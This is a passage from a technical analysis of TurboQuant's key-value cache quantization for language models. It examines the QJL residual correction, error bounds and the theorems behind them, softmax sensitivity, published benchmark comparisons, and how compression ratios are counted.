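$$\mathrm{Var}\,\big\langle q, Q_{\text{qjl}}^{-1}(Q_{\text{qjl}}(x))\big\rangle \le \frac{\pi}{2d}\,\lVert q\rVert^2.$$

Like QJL, the 1-bit MSE version stores the signs of a randomly transformed vector. QJL uses a larger constant, which removes the bias, and its transform has independent rows, whereas the rows of a rotation are perpendicular. Independent rows overlap by chance, so they measure some directions twice and others hardly at all, which makes the reconstruction considerably less accurate. *A Note on TurboQuant and the Earlier DRIVE/EDEN Line of Work* reports that in high dimensions the squared distance between a vector and its QJL reconstruction is about 1.57 times the vector's squared length,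 compared with 0.571 times for EDEN's unbiased 1-bit quantizer, which uses a rotation. Although QJL estimates inner products without bias, its reconstruction is therefore farther from the original vector than a vector of zeros would be.

### The inner-product version

Using QJL alone would waste the accuracy of the codebook, so the inner-product version applies it only to the error that the codebook leaves. With a budget of $b$ bits per coordinate, it stores a key of length 1 as follows:

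1. Quantize $x$ with the MSE version at $b-1$ bits, which gives a first reconstruction $\tilde{x}_{\text{mse}}$.
2. Compute the residual $r = x - \tilde{x}_{\text{mse}}$ and store its length $\lVert r\rVert$ as an ordinary number.
3. Multiply the residual by $S$ and store the $d$ signs, at one bit per coordinate.

The signs of $Sr$ would be the same if the residual were twice as long, which is why the method has to store the length separately. The final reconstruction adds the two parts:

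$$\tilde{x} = \tilde{x}_{\text{mse}} + \lVert r\rVert\,\frac{\sqrt{\pi/2}}{d}\,S^\top\,\mathrm{sign}(Sr).$$

A GPU can score a key without building this vector. It computes $Sq$ once per query and then, for each key, adds or subtracts the entries of $Sq$ according to the key's stored signs. It scales the total and adds it to the score from the codebook.

The corrected score is unbiased because QJL estimates $\langle q, r\rangle$ correctly on average for any residual $r$, and adding $\langle q, r\rangle$ to the codebook's score $\langle q, \tilde{x}_{\text{mse}}\rangle$ gives exactly $\langle q, x\rangle$. This requires $S$ to be independent of the rotation that produced the residual, a condition that some early implementations broke.

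### Theorem 2

Zandieh and colleagues' Theorem 2 states that, for every key of length 1 and every query $q$, the inner-product version is unbiased and its inner-product error satisfies

$$D_{\text{prod}} \le \frac{\sqrt{3}\,\pi^2\,\lVert q\rVert^2}{d}\cdot\frac{1}{4^b}.$$

The only source of error is QJL's estimate of the residual, whose variance is at most $\frac{\pi}{2d}\lVert q\rVert^2\lVert r\rVert^2$. The average of $\lVert r\rVert^2$ is the mean-squared error of the first stage, which has $b-1$ bits. So

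$$D_{\text{prod}} \le \frac{\pi}{2d}\,\lVert q\rVert^2\, D_{\text{mse}}(b-1),$$

and inserting the general bound from Theorem 1 gives Theorem 2. For 1 to 4 bits and a query of length 1, the theorem also lists approximate values, which come from the same formula.

| Total bits | MSE at one bit less | Multiplied by π/2 | Value in Theorem 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.571/d | 1.57/d |
| 2 | 0.363 | 0.570/d | 0.56/d |
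| 3 | 0.117 | 0.184/d | 0.18/d |
| 4 | 0.0345 | 0.054/d | 0.047/d |

In the first row, no bits are left for the codebook, so the residual is the whole key and the method reduces to plain QJL. The theorem's 4-bit value is too low because it uses the rounded 3-bit error of 0.03 instead of the 0.0345 that Ann and colleagues computed.

### What the bit costs

The bit used for the correction could instead have gone to the codebook. Comparing the two uses requires the random part of the MSE version's error. The MSE version's reconstruction has an average squared length of $1 - D_{\text{mse}}$, and the part along the key accounts for about $(1 - D_{\text{mse}})^2$ of that. The remainder, about $D_{\text{mse}}(1 - D_{\text{mse}})$, is perpendicular to the key and spreads evenly over the other directions. For a query of length 1 that is nearly perpendicular to the key, the estimated inner product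 therefore has a variance of about $D_{\text{mse}}(1 - D_{\text{mse}})/d$. At 4 bits this is 0.0094/d, compared with 0.054/d for the inner-product version, so using the bit for the correction gives between five and six times the variance.

D'Alberto, an engineer at AMD, gets a similar figure with a shorter derivation. Removing one bit from the codebook roughly quadruples the squared length of the residual, and QJL multiplies the variance by π/2. The combined ratio is 2π, or about 6.3, regardless of the dimension.

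The correction would raise the variance even if its extra bit took no storage. A codebook of $b-1$ bits without correction has a variance of about $D_{\text{mse}}(b-1)/d$ or slightly less, and adding the correction raises it to 1.57 times $D_{\text{mse}}(b-1)/d$. The only benefit is that the correction removes the bias, so it is worth using where the bias is large.

The bias is proportional to the inner product itself, while the random errors shrink as the dimension grows. The inner-product version should therefore have the smaller total error (squared bias plus variance) when the query and the key point in similar directions, when there are many dimensions, or when there are few bits. Setting the two totals equal gives the cosine of the angle between query and key at which the correction begins to pay:

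| Bits | 128 dimensions | 1,536 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| 4 | never | 0.57 |

For a 128-dimensional Llama-3.1-8B key, the one-bit correction therefore cannot lower the squared error of an attention score at 4 bits. At 3 bits, it could do so only if the query were almost exactly parallel to the key.

Zandieh and colleagues measured the errors in the setting that suits the correction better. They compared 1,000 query vectors with 100,000 entries from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia. An OpenAI model had converted the entries into vectors of 1,536 coordinates. The inner-product version was unbiased at every bit-width. At 2 bits, the spread of its errors did not depend on the size of the true inner product, while the bias of the MSE version grew with it. These results fit the formula. For vectors with an average inner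 product of 0.17, the largest in the test, the formula predicts a bias of 0.020 and a random error of 0.008 for the MSE version, and a random error of 0.019 for the inner-product version.

Even in this setting, the inner-product version had lower average error only at low bit-widths, and the MSE version overtook it as the number of bits grew. A vector in the cache has a twelfth as many coordinates as the vectors used here, so the MSE version overtakes at fewer bits.

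### How softmax responds to random errors

Squared error is only a rough guide to how much quantization harms attention, because softmax exponentiates the scores. Suppose a 128-coordinate key would score 20 if it were perfectly aligned with the query, and the relevant token scores 4, a cosine of 0.2. The formulas above then give these typical errors in its score.

| Bits | MSE version: average shift | MSE version: random error | Inner-product version: random error |
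|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.45 | 0.83 | 2.22 |
| 2 | −0.47 | 0.56 | 1.34 |
| 3 | −0.14 | 0.32 | 0.76 |
| 4 | −0.04 | 0.17 | 0.41 |

At 2 bits, a typical random error multiplies or divides a token's attention weight by about 1.7 in the MSE version and 3.8 in the inner-product version.

Random errors in the scores also bias the attention weights, even when the errors average to zero. An upward error increases $e^{\text{score}}$ by more than an equal downward error decreases it, so a normally distributed error with variance $\sigma^2$ raises the average of $e^{\text{score}}$ by a factor of $e^{\sigma^2/2}$. D'Alberto points out that this factor would cancel in the softmax if it applied equally to every token. It usually doesn't cancel when there is a single relevant token among thousands of irrelevant ones. The sum of the irrelevant tokens' weights is close to its expected value, which includes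 the factor, but the relevant token's weight depends on a single random error and usually doesn't increase by that much.

In the 2-bit example, the unbiased inner-product version multiplies the total weight of the irrelevant tokens by about 2.4, which cuts the relevant token's relative weight to 41% of the correct value. The biased MSE version lowers the relevant token's score by 0.47 but increases the weight of the irrelevant tokens much less, so the relevant token keeps 53% of its correct relative weight.

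Large random errors are more harmful in long contexts, because there are more irrelevant tokens that could outscore the relevant one. Among 100,000 tokens with a true score of 0 and independent errors, the largest error is typically 4.4 times the standard deviation. At 2 bits, the largest error is therefore about 2.5 for the MSE version, which is still below the relevant token's shrunken score of about 3.5. For the inner-product version it is about 5.9, well above the relevant token's unshrunken score of 4.

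D'Alberto used artificial keys to compare the codebook alone with the codebook plus the correction, at the same total number of bits. D'Alberto scored each by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true and the quantized attention weights, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The codebook alone did better in every test at 2, 8 and 128 dimensions. At 1,024 dimensions, it still did better for normally distributed keys and for keys confined to a small subspace, but the correction did better when a tenth of the keys were ten times as long as the rest.

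A second set of D'Alberto's tests is harder to interpret. On keys with heavy-tailed coordinates, the correction raised the median divergence from 0.167 to 0.377 at 4 bits but lowered it from 0.134 to 0.067 at 5 bits. It kept alternating between hurting and helping up to 7 bits, and it also clearly helped at 2 bits. D'Alberto writes in the abstract that the correction on keys was worse at every budget, but the paper's own table contradicts this. The variance formulas don't predict this alternation. The 4-bit keys in these tests also had a relative squared error of about 0.93, a hundred times the value in Theorem 1, so the quantizer seems to have differed from the one Zandieh and colleagues describe. For these reasons, the first set of results deserves more weight.

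### Tests on language models

Most of the developers who first implemented TurboQuant concluded that the correction did harm. Turney's *Resurrecting TurboQuant4* describes an early comparison in TurboQuant+, an open-source implementation. With a 3-bit codebook and the correction, perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, was 6.189. Ignoring the correction's bit lowered it to 6.176, and using that bit for a codebook of 16 centroids instead lowered it to 6.125, close to the 6.111 of an 8-bit cache.

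The variance formulas predict this ordering, but this test is weak evidence about QJL. Turney had found seven bugs in the code, some of them in the correction. One left out the multiplication by the random matrix, and another skipped the computation of the signs. Turney mentions fixing only the first of the seven, which was unrelated to the correction, before making the comparison.

Turney also collects results from other developers. scos-lab tested 3-bit caches on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Perplexity rose by 7.6% when the MSE version compressed both keys and values, and by 300% when the inner-product version compressed the keys. GPT-2's attention heads have only 64 coordinates, which doubles the variance compared with heads that have 128. Another developer's version with the correction was slightly better than an 8-bit cache at 2,000 tokens of context but 3.69% worse at 64,000. At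 that length, the 3-bit codebook alone was 0.49% worse than the 8-bit cache. These results would fit with random errors doing more damage in longer contexts.

Turney qualifies the verdict in an addendum dated 31 March 2026. Two developers had found that their poor results came from using the same random signs for the rotation and the projection, which breaks the independence that Theorem 2 relies on. Both got the correction to work with separate random signs. Turney gives no figures for the fixed versions, so it is unclear whether they beat a codebook with the same total number of bits.

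*OSCAR* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a competing cache quantizer called OScaR, includes a larger comparison of TurboQuant+ with and without QJL. Both versions ran at the 2.5-bit setting on OCRBench, a set of 1,000 questions about text in images. The table gives the number of correct answers.

| Model | Uncompressed | Without QJL | With QJL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6-vicuna-7B | 536 | 501 | 403 |
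| Qwen3-VL-8B | 858 | 847 | 626 |

Most of the loss came from a few kinds of question. With QJL, Qwen3-VL-8B still answered 266 of 300 simple text recognition questions correctly, compared with 270 without compression. On the 200 questions about documents such as forms and invoices, its score fell from 174 to 57, while the version without QJL scored 169. Su and colleagues therefore left QJL out of their main comparisons, which made TurboQuant a stronger competitor to their own method.

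This is the clearest measured evidence against the correction, but Su and colleagues don't describe how they added QJL back to TurboQuant+, which officially omits it, or whether its random numbers were independent of the rotation's. At 2.5 bits, giving one bit to QJL would also leave only 1.5 for the codebook, an unusually harsh tradeoff. The size of the drop may therefore reflect this setting as much as the method.

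The serving program vLLM also omits the correction. Its documentation cites a consensus of more than five independent groups that QJL "hurts attention quality by amplifying variance through softmax". In a guide to running TurboQuant on its GPUs, AMD also recommends omitting it. The developers read and cite each other's results, so these decisions are not all independent evidence.

vLLM offers a cheaper remedy, called norm correction, which stretches each reconstructed key back to its proper length. The reconstruction's length is typically $\sqrt{1 - D_{\text{mse}}}$, so dividing by it changes the average shrinkage from $1 - D_{\text{mse}}$ to about $\sqrt{1 - D_{\text{mse}}}$. At 3 bits the factor rises from 0.966 to 0.983, which removes about half of the bias without using a bit per coordinate. According to the documentation, this improves perplexity by about 0.8% at 4 bits.

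*TurboESM* (2026), a paper on a language model for proteins, adds a 1-bit correction to a 3-bit codebook and reports that removing it lowers the cosine similarity by 0.01 to 0.02. The correction stores the sign of each coordinate's residual and shifts the value by a fixed amount in that direction. Its formulas contain no random projection, so the result is not evidence for QJL. With three bits for the centroid and one for the direction, the method is equivalent to a 16-value codebook. It cannot have a lower error than the best 16-value codebook, although the paper claims that it does for normally distributed data.

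In their April 2025 paper, Zandieh and colleagues do not state which version they used for their own cache experiments. D'Alberto says the original method uses the MSE version for keys and the correction only for values, but the paper contains no such rule. Turney refers to an ablation on OpenReview in which the MSE version alone still beat the competing methods, so the published accuracy may not depend on QJL.

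### The case for an unbiased estimate

Unbiased scores are still useful because shrinkage may not be uniform in a real cache. Uniform shrinkage is fairly harmless, since it preserves the order of the tokens, but some systems keep the most recent tokens at 16 bits and compress only the older ones. At 2 bits, an old token with a true score of 4 then gets 3.5 while recent tokens keep their full scores, so the model gives too little attention to the distant text. Storing some channels at 3 bits and others at 2, as Zandieh and colleagues do in their 2.5-bit setting, also shrinks different parts of the same score by different amounts.

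QJL with a full random matrix is also unbiased for any residual. The shrinkage factors given above, by contrast, assume that the rotated coordinates follow the expected distribution, which a single Hadamard transform can fail to produce for some inputs. However, QJL's variance grows with the length of the residual. *Ablation, Statistical Inference, and Validation for KV-Cache Compression* (2026) finds that QJL helps with keys only when the residuals are short and the number of projections is much larger than the number of dimensions the keys effectively occupy. More projections reduce the variance, but each one adds a stored bit per key.

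D'Alberto makes a separate argument for using the correction on values. Errors in values do not pass through the exponential. If they are independent and average to zero, they partly cancel when the model attends to many tokens, whereas a bias does not. The argument is weaker when one token receives nearly all the weight, because there is little to average. The correction also makes individual values much less accurate, raising the squared distance between a 4-bit value and its reconstruction from 0.0095 to about 0.054 of the value's squared length.

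None of these arguments requires QJL specifically. The average shrinkage is known in advance from the codebook, so dividing every 2-bit score by 0.883 would remove the bias without using an extra bit. EDEN similarly corrects the bias with a scale factor computed for each vector. Ann and colleagues report that this gives a variance of 0.133/(d − 1) at 2 bits, less than a quarter of QJL's 0.57/d.

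## How close TurboQuant comes to the theoretical limit

Zandieh and colleagues call TurboQuant near-optimal because they prove a lower limit on the error of any quantizer. By their figures, the mean-squared error of the MSE version is at most about 2.7 times this limit. The error of the inner-product version is at most about 17 times the corresponding limit.

### Theorem 3

The limit applies to every quantizer that stores $b$ bits per coordinate, including those that make random choices. Theorem 3 states that for each such quantizer there is some vector $x$ of length 1 with

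$$D_{\text{mse}} \ge \frac{1}{4^b}.$$

The hard vector may differ from one quantizer to another, and a quantizer can do much better than the limit on other vectors.

The first part of the proof concerns deterministic quantizers and points that are uniformly random on the sphere. A quantizer with $bd$ bits has $2^{bd}$ possible reconstructions. In $d$ dimensions, adding one bit per coordinate multiplies that number by $2^d$, which roughly halves the typical distance to the nearest reconstruction and so quarters the squared error. With no bits, the best single reconstruction is the centre of the sphere, where the squared error is 1.

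Shannon's lower bound, a classical result of information theory, makes this argument precise. It uses the differential entropy $h(x)$, a measure of how spread out a random vector is. Storing $B$ bits can reduce the uncertainty about $x$ by at most $B$, so the residual has an entropy of at least $h(x) - B$. Among all residuals with mean-squared length $D$, the normally distributed one has the largest entropy, $\frac{d}{2}\log_2(2\pi e D/d)$. Combining the two facts gives

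$$D \ge \frac{d}{2\pi e}\, 2^{\,2(h(x)-B)/d}.$$

Zandieh and colleagues use the logarithm of the sphere's surface area as the entropy of a random point on the sphere. In high dimensions, nearly everything then cancels except $2^{-2B/d}$, which equals $1/4^b$ when $B = bd$.

The second part extends the limit to quantizers that make random choices. TurboQuant draws its rotation at random, so nobody can pick a vector in advance that is bad for that particular rotation. Yao's minimax principle shows that this does not help a quantizer escape the limit. Each draw of the random choices gives a fixed quantizer, whose average error over the sphere is at least $1/4^b$. The average over draws and vectors together is therefore also at least $1/4^b$, and at least one vector must have an error as large as the average:

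$$\max_x \mathbb{E}_Q\lVert x-\tilde{x}\rVert^2 \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_Q\,\mathbb{E}_x\lVert x-\tilde{x}\rVert^2 \;\ge\; \frac{1}{4^b}.$$

Ann and colleagues found a mistake in the first part. The surface of a sphere has no volume in $d$-dimensional space, so the entropy in Shannon's bound is not finite. They repaired the proof by applying the bound to the first $d-1$ coordinates, which determine the last one except for its sign. The corrected limit is $c_d\,(1/4)^{bd/(d-1)}$, where $c_d$ is slightly below 1 in high dimensions.

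The original theorem is false in low dimensions. On a circle ($d = 2$), 1 bit per coordinate gives 2 bits in total, enough to record which quarter of the circle a point lies in. Placing each reconstruction at the average position of its quarter gives a mean-squared error of 0.19, below the theorem's minimum of 0.25, and a random rotation gives every point this expected error. The mistake hardly matters for keys with 128 coordinates, where the corrected limit is 6% to 9% lower than $1/4^b$ at 1 to 4 bits per coordinate.

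### The gap in mean-squared error

The table compares the recomputed errors of the MSE version with the original limit. The last column converts the ratio into bits, counting each factor of 4 as one bit per coordinate.

| Bits per coordinate | TurboQuant's MSE | Limit $1/4^b$ | Ratio | Bits an ideal quantizer would save |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3634 | 0.2500 | 1.45 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.1175 | 0.0625 | 1.88 | 0.46 |
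| 3 | 0.0345 | 0.0156 | 2.21 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.0095 | 0.0039 | 2.43 | 0.64 |
| Many | 2.72/4ᵇ | 1/4ᵇ | 2.72 | 0.72 |

An ideal quantizer could match the error of 4-bit TurboQuant with about 3.36 bits. Using the original paper's rounded errors, 0.03 and 0.009, would understate the ratios in the last two numbered rows as 1.92 and 2.30. The corrected limit raises all the ratios for 128 coordinates by 7% to 10%.

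The ratio of TurboQuant's error to the theoretical limit grows with the bit-width because each extra bit divides the limit by 4 but divides TurboQuant's error by less than 4. *RateQuant* (2026), which distributes bits unevenly among attention heads, gives this factor as about 3.6 for TurboQuant. As the bit-width rises, the factor approaches 4 and the ratio levels off at $\sqrt{3}\pi/2 \approx 2.72$, the constant in Theorem 1.

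### The gap for inner products

The 2.7 applies only to mean-squared error, although the abstract of the April 2025 paper gives it as the distance from "these bounds" in general. For inner products, Theorem 3 adds that some pair of vectors of length 1 has

$$D_{\text{prod}} \ge \frac{1}{d}\cdot\frac{1}{4^b}.$$

This follows from the first limit. The squared distance between a vector and its reconstruction is the sum of the squared errors in its $d$ coordinates. Each coordinate is an inner product with a vector that has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so the squared error is at least $1/d$ of the total for at least one of these vectors.

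The upper bound in Theorem 2 is $\sqrt{3}\pi^2 \approx 17.1$ times the lower bound, a gap equivalent to about two bits per coordinate. This ratio is the MSE version's 2.72 multiplied by the 2π that the one-bit correction introduces. At the bit-widths used for the cache, the ratio is smaller but still 6.3, 9.1, 11.8 and 13.9 for 1, 2, 3 and 4 bits, respectively.

Most of this gap comes from QJL and the bit it uses, not from a lower limit that is too low. The proof of the limit ignores the requirement that estimates be unbiased, but by Ann and colleagues' calculation, EDEN's unbiased version, which only rescales the reconstruction, comes within a factor of about 2.7 of the limit at high bit-widths. In the abstract of the ICLR version, Zandieh and colleagues still describe both error rates as near-optimal "within a small constant factor". This is mathematically correct, since the factor of 17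 does not grow with the bit-width or the dimension, but 17 is large for a method whose purpose is to save one or two bits.

### Where the bits go

Two inefficiencies make up the factor of 2.72. *FibQuant* (Lee and Kim, 2026), a paper on another quantizer that rounds several coordinates together, separates the two with a formula for high bit-widths. One inefficiency is the box shape of the regions around TurboQuant's grid points. In high dimensions, rounder regions would reduce the error by a factor of up to $\pi e/6 \approx 1.42$, worth about a quarter of a bit.

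The remaining factor, about 1.91 or just under half a bit, arises because TurboQuant uses the same number of bits for every combination of indices, including those that almost never occur. At 2 bits, a reconstruction made only of outer centroids would be about 1.5 times as long as the key, and one made only of inner centroids would be less than half as long. After the rotation, nearly every key has about a third of its coordinates in the outer intervals and the rest in the inner ones, so most of the $2^{256}$ possible reconstructions go unused.

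Entropy coding recovers some of this waste by giving common indices shorter codes. At 2 bits, the two inner centroids each occur 34% of the time and the two outer ones 16%, so an ideal code would need 1.91 bits per index on average. At 1 bit, both indices are equally common, so entropy coding saves nothing. Zandieh and colleagues found the largest saving at 4 bits, where the ideal average is about 3.8 bits. They calculated that a practical code would save 5% without changing the reconstructions. They left entropy coding out because they thought the gain too small to justify a slower, more complicated method.

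Entropy coding saves little partly because the Lloyd-Max codebook places more centroids where coordinates are common, which evens out how often each index occurs. A codebook designed for entropy coding would have more levels, evenly spaced. At high bit-widths, combining such a codebook with entropy coding eliminates the entire factor of 1.91 and leaves only the loss from box-shaped regions.

The harder problem is that the codes vary in length. Lee and Kim point out that the GPU has to find and decode any token's key without first reading the others. With fixed-length codes, it can calculate the key's address from the token's position. With variable-length codes, the address depends on the lengths of all the earlier entries.

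Su, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *D-Quant* by reserving a fixed-size container for each token's keys in a layer and another for its values. If the codes do not fit, the encoder moves some numbers to nearby levels with shorter codes, choosing the changes that add the least error. The code lengths come from the normal distribution, so the method needs no sample data.

They measured the potential saving on cache vectors from Qwen3-8B, after rotating the vectors and subtracting their means. With eight evenly spaced levels, which take 3 bits at fixed length, ideal codes would save 0.72 bits per number for keys and 0.86 for values. The error for values was 7.9% of their squared length at an ideal average of 2.14 bits per number. This is about 1.5 times Theorem 3's limit for that number of bits, compared with 1.88 times for TurboQuant at 2 bits. The comparison leaves out the loss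 from making the codes fit the container. The measurements suggest that Zandieh and colleagues' figure of 5% understates how much entropy coding can save in a cache.

### Average errors and a fixed rotation

Theorems 1 and 2 give averages over rotations, but a deployed system keeps a single rotation. This makes little difference to the reconstruction error of a single key, because the errors of its 128 coordinates largely average out. At 1 bit, a key's squared error typically varies by only about 8% from one rotation to another.

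Attention scores tolerate error less well. D'Alberto notes that once the rotation is fixed, the error for a given query and key is also fixed, and generally not zero, even if the quantizer is unbiased. A key can stay in the cache for thousands of steps with the same residual, so the model makes nearly the same error whenever a similar query comes up.

An average also does not show how often large errors occur. RaBitQ, an earlier quantizer whose developers object to how the TurboQuant paper describes its guarantees, has a bound on the probability of a large error. Ann and colleagues derived a similar bound for TurboQuant's inner-product version, but it matches the best possible number of bits (up to a constant factor) only when the required accuracy is fairly low.

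The choice of rotation noticeably affected scores when Ann and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five random seeds. They stored keys at 3.5 bits and values at 2 bits and tested the model on LongBench-E, a collection of tasks with long inputs. TurboQuant's average score was 43.20, with a standard deviation of 0.20 between seeds, compared with 44.15 without compression. On the synthetic tasks, the standard deviation was 0.81, not much smaller than the average loss of 1.10 points. A single run on those tasks could therefore show almost no loss or about twice the average loss.

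### Hard vectors and real ones

Theorem 3 gives the limit for the worst-case input, and its proof uses vectors spread evenly over the whole sphere. The keys and values of a real model may not be distributed this way. Suppose all keys lay in a known 32-dimensional subspace. A quantizer with 2 bits for each of 128 coordinates has 256 bits in total, so it could store 32 numbers at 8 bits each, and the limit would fall from 1/16 to about 1/65,000. TurboQuant would not benefit, because its expected error is the same for every vector of a given length. Real caches are much less regular than this example, but several methods exploit their patterns to get below the worst-case limit.

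The limit also treats each vector separately. *Sequential KV Cache Compression via Probabilistic Language Tries* (2026) argues that the limit for a whole sequence is lower, because language is predictable and the cache is computed from the text. The compression ratios it derives are theoretical, but the point is sound. In principle, a program with the text and the model could recompute the whole cache instead of storing it, though this would take a lot of computation.

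### From small errors to right answers

Neither theorem covers the model's output. D'Alberto points out that when two scores are close, a small error can change which token gets most of the weight, so the layer's output is mostly the wrong token's value.

A modest difference in mean-squared error can therefore have a large effect. Lee and Kim compared FibQuant with the codebook-only form of TurboQuant on TinyLlama-1.1B, a small language model. At 2 bits per number, TurboQuant's perplexity was 3.6 times FibQuant's, even though no quantizer could reduce TurboQuant's worst-case squared error by much more than a factor of 1.9 at that bit-width. At 4 bits, FibQuant's perplexity was within 0.10 of the uncompressed model's. The effect of a given error depends on how close the model already is to failing, which only tests on the model can show. In their five-seed experiments, Ann and colleagues also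 had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct search for a sentence hidden in a long text. It scored 0.965 with the full cache and 0.933 with TurboQuant.

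## Counting the bits that are stored

The bit-widths in the theorems include only the codebook indices and, in the inner-product version, the QJL signs. A real cache must also store each vector's length, which adds little. Google's published compression ratios range from 4 to "at least 6", partly because they differ in what they include.

### One vector of 128 coordinates

In BF16, a key with 128 coordinates takes 128 × 16 = 2,048 bits, or 256 bytes. The 3-bit MSE version stores 128 indices of 3 bits each, or 384 bits, plus the key's length as a 16-bit number. The total is 400 bits, or 3.125 bits per coordinate, for a compression ratio of 2,048/400 ≈ 5.1.

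The 3-bit inner-product version stores 256 bits of indices and 128 sign bits, which also makes 384 bits. But it needs two lengths, one for the key and one for the residual, which bring the total to 416 bits. This is 3.25 bits per coordinate, a compression ratio of 4.9. The same counts apply to a value vector.

| Nominal bits | MSE version: bits stored per number | Saving over BF16 | Inner-product version: bits stored per number | Saving over BF16 |
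|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.125 | 7.5× | 2.25 | 7.1× |
| 3 | 3.125 | 5.1× | 3.25 | 4.9× |
| 4 | 4.125 | 3.9× | 4.25 | 3.8× |

Zandieh and colleagues say they store lengths "in floating-point precision" but don't specify how many bits they use. If the lengths take 32 bits, the overhead doubles and the two compression ratios at 3 bits fall to 4.9 and 4.6. The overhead per number also doubles in models whose heads have 64 coordinates.

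The rotation matrix and the codebook add little to the total storage because all tokens share them. A 128 × 128 matrix in BF16 takes 32 KiB, a quarter of what one token adds to an uncompressed Llama-3.1-8B cache. At the model's full context length, the 3-bit MSE version would shrink the cache from 16 GiB to a little over 3 GiB.

### What "zero overhead" means

In the March 2026 post, Zandieh and colleagues call QJL a "zero-overhead, 1-bit trick" and write that PolarQuant eliminates the memory overhead of traditional methods. For TurboQuant, "zero overhead" can only mean that it stores no offset and scale for each small block, since it still stores the vectors' lengths.

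In the inner-product version, the two 16-bit lengths add 0.25 bits per coordinate. An ordinary quantizer with blocks of 128 adds the same amount for its offset and scale, so the inner-product version saves nothing by comparison, and the MSE version saves 0.125 bits per coordinate. With blocks of 32, the ordinary quantizer adds 1 bit per coordinate, so the inner-product version saves 0.75 bits and the MSE version saves 0.875.

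At large block sizes, the rotation therefore helps mostly by improving accuracy, because it spreads out the extreme values that would otherwise increase a block's scale.

### The 2.5-bit and 3.5-bit settings

The accuracy results in the April 2025 paper use 2.5 and 3.5 bits, although an index has to be a whole number of bits. Zandieh and colleagues get the fractions by splitting the 128 channels into two groups. They apply a separate instance of TurboQuant to each group and give more bits to the outlier channels, whose values are much larger than the rest. The split has to come before the rotation, which removes the outliers by giving every coordinate the same distribution.

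The paper describes the 2.5-bit setting as 32 outlier channels at 3 bits and 96 other channels at 2 bits, and prints the sum as

$$\frac{32 \times 3 + 96 \times 2}{128} = 2.5.$$

The printed result of 2.5 is an arithmetic error. The numerator is 96 + 192 = 288, and 288/128 is 2.25. The average would be 2.5 if the outlier channels got 4 bits instead of 3, or if 64 channels got 3 bits and 64 got 2. Counting the stored lengths would also give 2.5, because two instances of the MSE version need two lengths, and 288 bits of indices plus two 16-bit lengths come to 320 bits for 128 numbers. The printed formula doesn't include lengths, though, so the match may be a coincidence.

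For 3.5 bits, the paper says only that a different ratio of outlier to regular channels raises the average. That can't be the whole explanation, because a mix of 2-bit and 3-bit channels can't average more than 3 bits, so some channels must have at least 4. Half the channels at 4 bits and half at 3 would average 3.5, as would 32 channels at 5 bits and 96 at 3.

The gain from splitting depends on how much of a vector's length the outlier channels hold. Suppose 32 channels hold 80% of a key's squared length. With 2 bits for every channel, the expected squared error is 0.117 of the squared length. Raising the 32 large channels to 3 bits lowers it to

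$$0.8 \times 0.0345 + 0.2 \times 0.117 \approx 0.051,$$

which is less than half, for an extra quarter of a bit per number. With 4 bits for those channels, the error is about 0.031, lower than the MSE version achieves with 3 bits for everything. If the 32 channels held only their proportional 25% of the squared length, however, raising them to 3 bits would lower the error only to 0.097.

Splitting also doubles the number of lengths. If 2.5 and 3.5 bits count only indices and signs, adding 16-bit lengths brings the totals to 2.75 and 3.75 bits in the MSE version, and 3 and 4 bits in the inner-product version. The paper lists TurboQuant at 3.5 bits and Google's own PolarQuant at 3.9, so TurboQuant may use slightly fewer bits than PolarQuant or slightly more, depending on the version and on what the 3.5 includes.

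The exact totals are uncertain because the paper doesn't specify the version. The March 2026 post describes the QJL stage as part of TurboQuant, which suggests the inner-product version, but the post doesn't distinguish keys from values.

### Choosing the outlier channels

Zandieh and colleagues also do not say how they pick the outlier channels. They write only that their treatment is consistent with two earlier papers, QJL and RotateKV. There are at least three ways to pick them, which differ in what they store and how much they depend on data.

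An operator could run sample texts through the model beforehand and fix the channels for each attention head. This takes almost no storage, but it is calibration, which Zandieh and colleagues say data-oblivious methods do not need. The software could instead choose the channels from the user's prompt during prefill. It would then store, for each head, one 128-bit mask for the keys and one for the values, or 8 KiB per conversation for Llama-3.1-8B. This needs no sample data, but the choice still depends on the data and could become outdated as the model generates text unlike the prompt.

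The third way is to choose the 32 channels separately for every vector. This adapts best, but storing each choice as a 128-bit mask adds one bit per number, the overhead that TurboQuant was supposed to remove. Even an ideal code for the positions of 32 channels out of 128 would take about 100 bits per vector.

The guarantee on each group holds in all of these cases, as long as the random rotation is independent of the choice of channels, because Theorem 1 applies to any vector, including one made of selected channels. But the benefit of the extra bits depends on the data. If the operator fixes the channels in advance and a key has all its length in the other 96, the error is the same as with the 2-bit codebook, and the extra bits are wasted. The rotation and the codebook are data-oblivious, but the settings behind the paper's headline accuracy add a step that helps only if real keys have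 outliers and the method finds them.

An independent reproduction suggests that this step matters. In *AnchorKV*, a paper on a competing method, Khalaf, Shamshoum and colleagues (2026) tried a fixed split of the channels and scored about 7 points lower on LongBench than with the full cache. Their split may have differed from Google's, since the TurboQuant paper doesn't give its selection rule. They then followed public implementations that keep the four largest channels of each key at 16 bits and store the rest at 3 bits. They also left the 128 most recent tokens uncompressed. This version scored close to the full cache.

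Khalaf and colleagues call it a 3.5-bit setting. Four channels at 16 bits and 124 at 3 bits make 436 bits, or 3.4 per number. The positions of the four channels take another 7 bits each and the length takes 16, which brings the total to 3.75 bits per number and the compression to about 4.3 times. The recent tokens add almost 0.4 bits per number to the average in a text of 4,096 tokens, but only about 0.05 in one of 32,768.

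### Reconciling the published ratios

The paper's results table lists the full cache at 16 bits per number, so the paper's compression ratios are relative to a 16-bit cache. The March 2026 post doesn't include a baseline for its memory claim. The table below shows the maximum number of bits per number that would achieve each published ratio, starting from 16 bits.

| Published saving | Where it appears | Most bits per number it allows | Setting that fits |
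|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | Retrieval test, April 2025 paper | 4.00 | 3.5 bits |
| "at least" 4.5× | LongBench, April 2025 paper | 3.56 | 3.5 bits, if this includes the lengths |
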